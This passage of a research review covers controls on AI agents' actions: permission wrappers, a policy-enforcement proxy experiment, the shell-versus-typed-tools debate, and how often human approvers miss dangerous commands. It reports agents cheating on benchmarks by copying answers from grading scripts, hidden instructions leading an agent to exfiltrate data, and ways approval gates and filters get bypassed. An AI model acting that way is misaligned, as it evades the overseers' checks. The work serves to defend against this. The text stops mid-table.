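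Another common fault is a credential that permits more than the operation needs. OWASP describes a tool for reading data whose database login can also insert, update and delete. The extra permissions have no effect as long as the tool's code is correct, but they increase the damage a bug or an injected query can do. OWASP also warns against tools that act for one user through an account with access to everyone's files. In the clean-up, a wrapper with its own login should also check who is giving the agent instructions. Otherwise an intern who isn't allowed to delete accounts could ask the agent to delete them.

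Finally, the wrapper's own code can be wrong. If the developer forgets the condition on `created_at`, the operation will delete yesterday's test accounts, contrary to its name and description. The code can also become wrong without changing. If the sales team starts setting `is_test` on demonstration accounts for prospective customers, the wrapper will delete those as well. Millstone and colleagues recommend that each of these definitions have a named owner, who reviews it whenever the meaning of a field changes.

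Developers can at least test wrappers before any agent uses them. Millstone and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into their own enforcement code, and their tests detected all 23 that changed the code's behaviour. A developer could check a wrapper's tests in the same way, by deleting each condition from the query in turn and confirming that some test fails.

### Separate read and write tools

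Building a wrapper for every effect takes work, and a developer can't always predict what an agent will need to look up. As a compromise, the developer can keep a fairly broad tool for reading and put stricter controls on writing.

Microsoft's cloud agent has one tool for commands that read from the Azure cloud and another for commands that change it. A similar pair handles Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The sample policy allows every Azure read command and `kubectl get`, which lists what is running. It requires approval for `kubectl apply`, which changes a deployment, and denies `kubectl delete`. The control layer can distinguish reads from writes by which tool is called, which partly identifies the operation. The arguments are still command strings, so the control layer has to parse them to find the resource and the extent of the operation.

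An "ask" rule in this product pauses for approval only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode the agent approves the call automatically, so an administrator who relied on the sample policy would get no prompt before a deployment changed. A deny rule blocks the call in both modes, and the settings for one agent or conversation can't weaken it. However, an administrator can write a hook (a script that evaluates each call) that overrides a deny rule.

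For the account clean-up, a developer could let the agent run any query through a read-only login and make `delete_test_accounts` its only way to change the data. The agent could then investigate why 300 accounts match when the company expected 60. A read-only login is more reliable than checking that the query begins with SELECT, because a SELECT statement can call a function that changes data. The login should also exclude columns such as email addresses and password hashes, because an agent that has read customers' email addresses can leak them through any tool that sends messages.

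OpenDev, which Bui describes, instead separates read and write access by time. In Plan Mode the agent has only read-only tools, and in Normal Mode it can also write. The agent can explore a repository in Plan Mode without changing it, but in Normal Mode it has the shell again, so its commands can still have hidden effects.

### An experiment with typed operations

Millstone and colleagues measure the effects of this kind of control in the most detail. All four work for Redpanda Data, a software vendor that uses a fuller version of the same system in production. They call the approach out-of-band policy enforcement because the policy operates outside the model's reasoning and the agent can't edit or bypass it.

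A proxy sits between the agent and a business service and keeps the service's credential. A connector translates each call into a typed operation on a typed resource, such as "list issues". The proxy then permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. Before forwarding a permitted call, the proxy may narrow it, for example by adding a filter or lowering the number of records. When the service responds, the proxy removes records, fields and secrets that the agent should not receive, and passes on the rest.

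Two policies control these decisions. The owner policy, written by whoever is responsible for the data, sets the most that any agent can do. An agent policy can add restrictions for one agent but can't grant anything. Suppose the owner policy permits a query q with a limit of n records and returns the fields F_S. An agent policy adds the condition t (only this team's issues), a limit of 100 and its own list of fields, F_A. The proxy combines them as follows:

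- query: q AND t
- limit: min(n, 100)
- fields: F_S ∩ F_A

None of these can allow more than the owner did. Adding a condition can't admit more records, the smaller of two limits can't be larger than n, and the fields common to both lists are all on the owner's list. If T(S) is the set of exchanges with the service that the owner policy permits, and T(S, A) is the set that remains after adding the agent policy, then T(S, A) ⊆ T(S). The service's credential further limits what can happen. By contrast, Microsoft's settings for a single agent or conversation can only add permissions, within the limits of the global deny rules.

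The proof of this property assumes that the proxy sees every call, the connector describes every relevant field, and a combined filter requires all of its conditions to be met. It also doesn't protect against a policy that the owner has made too generous.

#### The trials

The experiment used 71 tasks, grouped into 35 scenarios, on mock versions of Jira (which tracks issues in software projects) and ServiceNow (which handles IT requests). The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all of which now have stronger successors. The researchers planned to run every task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. Their main comparison is between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and agents with the same prompt plus the proxy, with 852 trials planned for each group.

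They used three main measures:

- A trace failure occurs when protected data enters the agent's context, when an exact protected value appears in its final answer, or when a forbidden change to the service completes. Recorded data determines this, without a model's judgement.
- A task is fulfilled if a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, finds that the agent did what the user requested, even if the policy should have stopped it.
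- A completion is safe and useful if it has no trace failure, the agent made the expected tool calls and finished, and the judge finds that the agent did the permitted work without revealing a protected fact.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
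| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

These rates give every trial equal weight, so scenarios with many tasks count for more. The largest scenario had 12 tasks, while 23 of the 35 had only one. The differences are smaller in the researchers' main analysis, which gives each scenario equal weight. Trace failures fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completions rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With GPT-5 as the judge, the rise in safe and useful completions was 19.1 points.

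Most of the trace failures came from data the model read. Forbidden changes, the danger in the account clean-up, happened in 5.5% of trials without the proxy and in none with it. That is a real improvement, but the headline fall from 57.6% overstates the benefit for someone who mainly wants to prevent bad deletions.

Much of the 18-point fall in fulfilled tasks could be due to the 12 of 71 tasks (17%) in which the policy was meant to deny the requested operation (10 tasks) or hold it (2 tasks). The judge counted all 12 as unfulfilled. Agents with the proxy fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which it was meant to alter a request or response, and 90.0% of the 5 in which it was meant to change nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate a false alarm rate for ordinary work.

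The results support limiting what a wrapper returns, because an operation can be narrow in what it does and still return too much. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers added the protections one layer at a time. Controls on calls, queries and whole records prevented trace failures in only 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, hiding individual values and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets inside free text raised it to 100%.

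The proxy also worked against persistent users. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an adversary that rephrased its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. The adversary caused trace failures in 74.9% of completed runs without the proxy and in 0.9% with it. But it didn't know how the proxy worked and didn't probe the proxy's connectors for faults.

#### What still leaked and what remains untested

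Across all 1,065 trials with the full proxy, including some outside the main comparison, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a person's visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden email field and found two matches for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". These counts revealed facts about the addresses without displaying them. The researchers suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting the number of queries, but tested none of these.

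The mock services also had a fault similar to the one in the SQL example above. In 116 trials of the main comparison, their query evaluator failed to handle a filter that combined the agent's conditions with the policy's, and in 65 of them the resulting filter was too broad. Excluding all 116 trials lowers the main estimate only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points, but the fault shows how much a wrapper depends on the system behind it.

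The experiment did not test the company's production write controls, which matter most for an operation like `delete_test_accounts`. It also did not test limits that depend on earlier calls, such as a daily total, or human approval that survives a restart and later resumes the action. The released proxy can hold a call but never sends it on. Because the researchers chose tasks to which the policy usually applied, the results show how well the proxy works when it is needed, but not how often it would interfere with everyday requests.

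### The dispute over shell-only agents

Narrow tools prevent useful work when a task needs something the developer didn't foresee. Some builders have therefore given their agents little more than a shell. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), a developer who regularly rebuilds an agent from scratch describes removing every tool except Bash, a common shell, and a viewer for images and other media. The developer argues that models now write short command-line programs so well that separate tools for reading, editing and searching slow them down. A few months earlier, the same developer had argued for such tools. The post reports, without giving figures, that the shell-based agent did as well as the one with separate tools or better on the same coding tasks.

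The post proposes running a shell with controls in the harness, which should restrict file paths, network access and destructive actions. The operating system can enforce the first two limits, but the harness has to detect a destructive action before it can restrict it, and a command like `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

The best measurements on this side come from Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, most of whom work at Microsoft. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with chat, file storage and project tools, and the researchers used 174 of its tasks. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. The agents had typed tools, a shell, or both. In a further arrangement called programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that can act only by calling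 the typed tools. The scores give partial credit:

| Benchmark and model | Typed tools | Programs over typed tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The shell-only agents also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the average task cost $0.37 with a shell and $1.20 with typed tools. The advantage was largest in software engineering, while the choice of tools made little difference in corporate law.

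Some of the gap may come from the particular typed tools used. TheAgentCompany has none, so the researchers wrote 60, which covered the functions relevant to the tasks but not everything the shell could reach. Agents with only typed tools failed mostly by leaving work incomplete or running into access problems, and a better set of tools might have prevented some of those failures. But a company that builds its own wrappers faces the same difficulty, so the loss is realistic, though its size may not generalize.

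The scores measure useful work, not dangerous actions. During development, Mak and colleagues noticed that agents with a shell sometimes cheated by copying answers from grading scripts in a public repository, or by reading the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. The agents found these shortcuts because a shell can reach things that nobody meant to offer, which is also true of a shell with access to a customer database.

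Evidence from coding is less one-sided. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three arrangements for Claude Code and Codex: their normal tools, a shell with tools for browsing files, and a single tool that runs code. The share of tasks solved differed by less than three percentage points between arrangements. Compared with the cheaper of the other two arrangements, the single tool cut costs by 24.6% for Claude Code on computing tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on repairs to existing software. For Claude Code on repairs, it appeared to cost 14.4% more, though this could be chance. Because all three arrangements could run arbitrary code, the results don't show what an agent loses without a broad tool. They do suggest that, for agents that can run arbitrary code, the choice of tools now affects cost more than success.

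This may be a recent change. Yang and colleagues note that SWE-agent's creators found that dedicated tools raised the earlier coding agent's score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, by 10.7 points over a plain shell. Newer models seem to need less such help. If so, the remaining reason to prefer dedicated tools is that a control layer can check them.

A shell can also be worse at the task itself. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (2026), Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation company Braintrust, compared several ways to answer questions about a collection of GitHub issues. An agent that queried a database in SQL got every answer right, at a cost of $0.51 and in 45 seconds. An agent with Bash got 52.7% right, at $3.34 and in 401 seconds. An agent with both also reached 100% by checking its SQL results against the files, but used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.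 SQL is itself a broad tool, so the comparison doesn't show that narrow operations work better, but it does favour separating read access from write access, so that the agent can query freely through a read-only login.

The two sides partly agree. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where a company can isolate the code it runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools. With programmatic tool calling, the program may be as obscure as `cleanup.py`, but every effect has to pass through a typed operation that the control layer can check. The program can still call that operation a thousand times in a loop, so limits across calls become more important. Programmatic tool calling also loses most of the shell's advantage, scoring 21.2 points below the shell on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points below it on APEX-Agents.

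Isolation works well when the agent's output is a file or a code change that someone can inspect before using it. It isn't enough for the account clean-up, because the company wants the accounts deleted from the live database. A developer could give the agent a shell in a sandbox, with no login or network route to the database, and make `delete_test_accounts` its only way to change an account. None of the studies above measured quite this arrangement. Mak and colleagues found that agents with both a shell and typed tools scored about as well as those with a shell alone, but on TheAgentCompany their shell could reach the same services as the tools. The agents kept using the shell, with a median of 6 shell calls in each task that involved it. A developer who adds a wrapper should therefore expect the agent to keep using the shell for anything the shell can still reach.

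## Holding an action for human review

Developers can write wrappers only for operations they foresee, and an agent with a shell will keep using it for everything else. If nobody has built `delete_test_accounts`, the control layer can still hold `python cleanup.py` until a person approves or rejects it. This protects the database only if the reviewer notices a bad command and the command that later runs is the one the reviewer approved.

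### From request to decision

A gate needs a rule for which actions to hold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules first, then allow rules that pass low-risk actions, and leaves the rest for a person to decide. The designer sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. The gate stops safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and the sorting becomes hard to maintain if they are too fine.

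The harness then has to pause the task in a way that lets it resume where it stopped. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes how CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, does this. CUGA's model writes code that calls tools, and CUGA scans the code for tools that need approval before running it. If it finds one, it puts the task in a waiting state and resumes only after someone approves, unless an administrator has configured automatic approval. A reviewer may take hours to answer, and a restart in that time could lose the request, so a harness should also save the request to disk with the exact call, the time and the name of the user who set the task.

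The reviewer usually sees the tool's name and its arguments. For the account clean-up, the reviewer sees `python cleanup.py`, which is no more information than the control layer had. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, mostly because the user had let actions run without prompts.

With a coding agent, the approver is normally the user who set the task, and that user may have no authority over customer records. Deployment systems can be stricter. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) explains that a job targeting a protected environment waits until a designated reviewer approves it. The rule that requires a reviewer also needs protection. Hossen edited one line of a configuration file from a public repository and lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on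 the approved policy file still passed because that file had not changed.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a review request that times out because nobody answers should count as refused. OpenClaw denies a command by default when it can't reach any interface to ask for approval. An operator can configure a different fallback, but not for certain risky forms, such as code typed directly into the command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to a design with several enforcement layers, where an action goes ahead only if every relevant layer confirms it. The drawback is lost work, since an agent running overnight would stop at its first request and wait until morning.

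A refusal can also be ambiguous. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my passwords file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

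### Tying the approval to what runs

A reviewer approves an action at one moment and the harness runs it at another, so an attacker or an ordinary edit can change the action in between. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with agents that act through a web browser. A malicious page can show a harmless recipient while the user reads the approval request, then substitute another recipient when the browser submits the form. The proposed defence, called execution binding, has three steps:

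1. Record the recipient and the amount that the user approved.
2. Compare them with the values in the outgoing request at the moment of sending.
3. If any value differs, cancel the action and ask again.

Human review works well for a payment, whose important details are in the request itself. The effect of a command such as `python cleanup.py` also depends on files, so OpenClaw checks the files a command names. It refuses a command that starts an interpreter such as Python if it can't tell which files to check. But `cleanup.py` may read a database's address from another file, `settings.toml`, which the command doesn't name. If a colleague edits that file after the approval, a check on `cleanup.py` won't detect the change.

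Hossen gives a precise account of what an approval should cover. Let A(R, t) be the authority set, meaning all the files in repository R that task t is configured to read. An approval stores a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the files do, for some set of files S. The approval is:

- **sound** if S contains every file in A(R, t), so that no relevant edit goes unnoticed
- **exact** if S = A(R, t), so that unrelated edits don't force a new approval

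If a tool loads every file in a folder, S must also cover the folder's list of files. Otherwise, someone could add a file without changing any digest. A simpler method is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository and run exactly that snapshot. This is always sound, but any later edit, even a correction to the documentation, invalidates the approval.

Hossen examined the history of 20 public repositories in which an approved file led to others. Of 5,251 recorded changes, 542 altered the approved file or one it led to. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file itself was untouched, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. The share is uncertain because there were only 20 repositories (95% interval 35.6% to 70.6%), and it ranged from 1 of 24 for one kind of project to 145 of 184 for another. These were ordinary edits, not attacks, so they show how often an approval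 goes out of date unnoticed. An approval that covered all the files would have needed renewal at about one change in ten.

Listing the files is the hard part. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the lists, and in 59 of 62 runs they included every file that a manual audit had found. However, the agents listed up to five different sets for the same task, and two of the three failures left out all the files that defined the deployment. Nothing in those two records showed that they were incomplete. People also found the job hard, and the audit changed 22 of the 30 draft lists. Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

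Even a perfect list covers only files in the repository. Suppose a reviewer approves `cleanup.py` at ten o'clock, when it would delete 60 accounts, and at noon the sales team marks 200 more as test accounts. No file has changed, but the script will now delete 260 accounts. Approving `delete_test_accounts(90, 60)` would be safer, because the wrapper deletes nothing if more than 60 accounts match.

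Approvals also differ in how long they last. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot distinguish a one-time approval from one that covers a session or longer. A user can also write an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt until someone removes the rule. Hossen found that these rules in Codex and Claude Code check the text of a command but not the contents of any file. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for `python cleanup.py`, every later version of the script can also run without a prompt.

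### Gates by tool name and by effect

CUGA's gate works from a list of tool names, which a developer can check easily and which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and an early filter blocks the request. Shlomov and colleagues then assume that a rephrased version gets past the filter. The agent writes code to drop a database, and the gate holds the code for a person to confirm. The researchers measured how many tasks the agent completed under the whole policy system, but not how many dangerous calls the gate caught.

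Choosing which calls to hold by tool name works less well for broad tools. A gate on `run_shell` holds every shell command, including one that lists a folder. If the gate is only on `drop_database`, the agent can run `python cleanup.py` without review, even if the script drops the database. The company would like to hold any call that has a particular effect, such as deleting customer records or sending private data outside the organisation, whichever tool the agent uses.

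One way to build this is to label each tool with the kinds of effect it can have. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a proxy in which a language model reads a tool's name, description and input schema and assigns labels such as "delete", "send" or "spend". On 100 tools that were new to the model, its main label matched human annotators' 90.0% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69.0% of the time. In a simulation of rules that forbade each kind of action, the labelling missed 14% of the tools that a rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Like MCP's annotations, the labels depend on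 the server's own description and apply to the tool rather than the call.

Another approach is to track what the agent has already done. Tallam's example is a rule that forbids an agent to send anything outside the company after it has read confidential material in the same session. The control layer can apply this rule without analyzing the message. The rule will also stop harmless messages, so holding messages for review may be better than refusing them. Tallam tested the speed and internal correctness of the decision software, but not how well the rules work with a live agent.

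Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) track data more closely in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. As with the leaked API key, nothing in the final call looks wrong on its own.

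Their monitor records the ancestry of each file, meaning the data it came from. When the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all of their ancestry:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The monitor treats every input as a possible source of the file's contents, which can cause false alarms but keeps it from losing track of sensitive data. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the data's ancestry with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

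Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor with two small language models, using it to refuse both violations and unknowns. In 120 attack runs for each model, the number with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of harmless tasks completed, also out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. Without the record of earlier steps, the monitor's detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86.2% to 20.0%. When some records of the agent's actions were missing, refusing every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

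A monitor like this would probably return "unknown" for `python cleanup.py`, because it can't determine in advance what the script will affect. Hossain and colleagues suggest having the software decide the clear cases and send the unknown ones to a person, listing the missing evidence.

Yan tested whether users can set good rules for themselves based on an action's effects. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those that a model passed to them, and a third began by writing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

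The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Including the time for writing rules, this group spent an average of 128.8 seconds on permissions, compared with 142.1 seconds for the people who reviewed every action, but that difference could be due to chance. The rules group blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because a participant approved them at the prompt. Sorting actions by effect doesn't help much if people approve the ones held for review. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Yan also recruited some participants only for the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

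### How often reviewers stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the auto mode classifier.

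The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
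| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate was therefore 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the classifier. If the company had stopped every command that either one rejected, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers added little because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (14.6%). The 5.2% figure is based on only six cases, but there is no sign in it that people make up for the classifier's mistakes.

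The testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier. The danger was also clear from the text of the commands. A reviewer who sees only `python cleanup.py` has less information, so the experiment may overstate how well people would catch hidden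 effects.

Two smaller experiments found that people caught far more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, and 20 of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description of the action. In Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or refused each action.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
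| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 5.9% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Yan's bad requests, for instance, were actions that nobody had asked for, and some of them, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were hardly dangerous. But the proportion of bad requests probably explains some of the gap. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has more reason to keep looking than someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in most real work. They also found that the miss rate fell to 24.2% when the prompt explained the consequences of the action, so part of the problem is what reviewers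 are shown.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone can't settle the matter. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, m the reviewer's miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

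approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p · m

Suppose 3% of requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer, with m = 0 and f = 0, approves 97% of requests. Someone who ignores the prompts and refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were dangerous, as the vendor did in the experiment with the testers.

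Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' response to Claude Code's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people read plans. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects the quality of what people review as well as how closely they review it.

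The settings users choose are better evidence that they tire of prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as one that permits every command starting with `python`. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Either kind of rule would let `python cleanup.py` run without a prompt in the ordinary mode. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

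Some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working in a sandbox, but others had few alternatives. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems from papers and open-source projects and also looked at commercial agents. They found that the commercial products tend to offer automated review by a model as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control how this review works. A developer who wants neither can switch the prompts off, but this removes the protection they provide.

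Salerno and colleagues draw a related lesson for products that learn from users' past decisions. People approve repeated requests out of habit or because they have a deadline, so a series of approvals isn't good evidence that they want the product to approve such requests for them.

### Whether reviewers grow less careful with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over months. Each had reviewed at least 10 code changes written by AI agents in public GitHub repositories in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Across ten stages of experience, it rose from 27.9% at the first stage to 42.4% at the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

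Yu and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that reviewers approved more because the agents were getting better. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, and the code changes didn't get smaller. Approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. The researchers think the fall in comments suggests habituation, because a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent for good reasons would still inspect its code closely. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, which weakens this argument. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the change.

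The median time to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time as well as reading time, so the increase could be due to a longer backlog rather than more careful reading.

Code review also differs from approving an action. A code reviewer can read the full change and run tests before anyone merges it, and the project can usually reverse it afterwards. A person at a permission prompt often has only a command and a few seconds, and a deletion they approve may be permanent. The low approval rates in the study suggest that code reviewers were still using judgement at the end. The study supports the idea that scrutiny of agents' work can decline over months, but it can't show how fast attention to permission prompts declines.

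*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they review the agent's code and its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. By type of action, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Careful code review does not catch these effects, because a leaked password, for example, leaves no trace in the finished code.

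Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone won't fix the problem, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review.

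Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of careful and routine approval. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and others blamed deadlines.

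Both surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and neither used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues also had to discard most of their 583 submissions, many because respondents had completed them too quickly to be credible. The surveys are more useful for explaining how people treat prompts than for estimating how many dangerous actions they approve.

To counter the decline, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long unbroken runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed. They haven't tested any of these measures.

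### What a human reviewer can add

The results so far are discouraging, but come mostly from situations where reviewers had little special knowledge to use. In the account clean-up, an employee may know that Testa is a customer, or that the sales team has started marking demonstration accounts as tests. An automated check can't take this into account if nobody has written it down. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure the advantage of such knowledge, because the testers were working in an unfamiliar environment and the commands would have been dangerous almost anywhere. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

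Users who review actions also know what they want and can legitimately extend an agent's task, whereas a control layer can only estimate whether they would agree. In Yan's experiment, 34 people had to approve or reject every action. Of these, 30 let the agent phone the airport, although the task hadn't called for it, but only 7 let it announce their trip in public. Both actions counted as overreach, but the participants clearly distinguished between them, and some of those who allowed the phone call may have been glad of the help.

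The practitioner surveys suggest that people apply this kind of knowledge when they have a reason to. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. The interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. People can consider these factors only if the prompt shows them, and a bare command often doesn't.

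Developers seem to pay most attention to whether the agent is doing what they asked. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject many more plans than commands. Most developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) or when their instructions were ambiguous (57%).

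A company could ask a person to review the agent's plan once instead of reviewing every command. To clean up test accounts, the agent might propose deleting up to 60 accounts that carry the test marker and have been idle for 90 days. The reviewer could object that the marker now covers demonstration accounts, or that 60 seems too many. But approving the plan is safe only if the control layer can check that the agent's later calls follow it. The control layer can compare `delete_test_accounts(90, 60)` with the plan directly, but the command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show which accounts the script will delete, so the reviewer would still need to find that out.

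## Showing the reviewer effects instead of commands

A reviewer who receives `python cleanup.py` has to find out which accounts the script will delete, and few people will do that work at a permission prompt. It is worth trying to have the harness do some of it for them. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers missed less than half as many bad requests when the prompt explained an action's consequences.

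The harness can get this information by analysing the tool's code, asking the target system for a dry run, or staging the changes:

| Method | What goes in | What the reviewer sees | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
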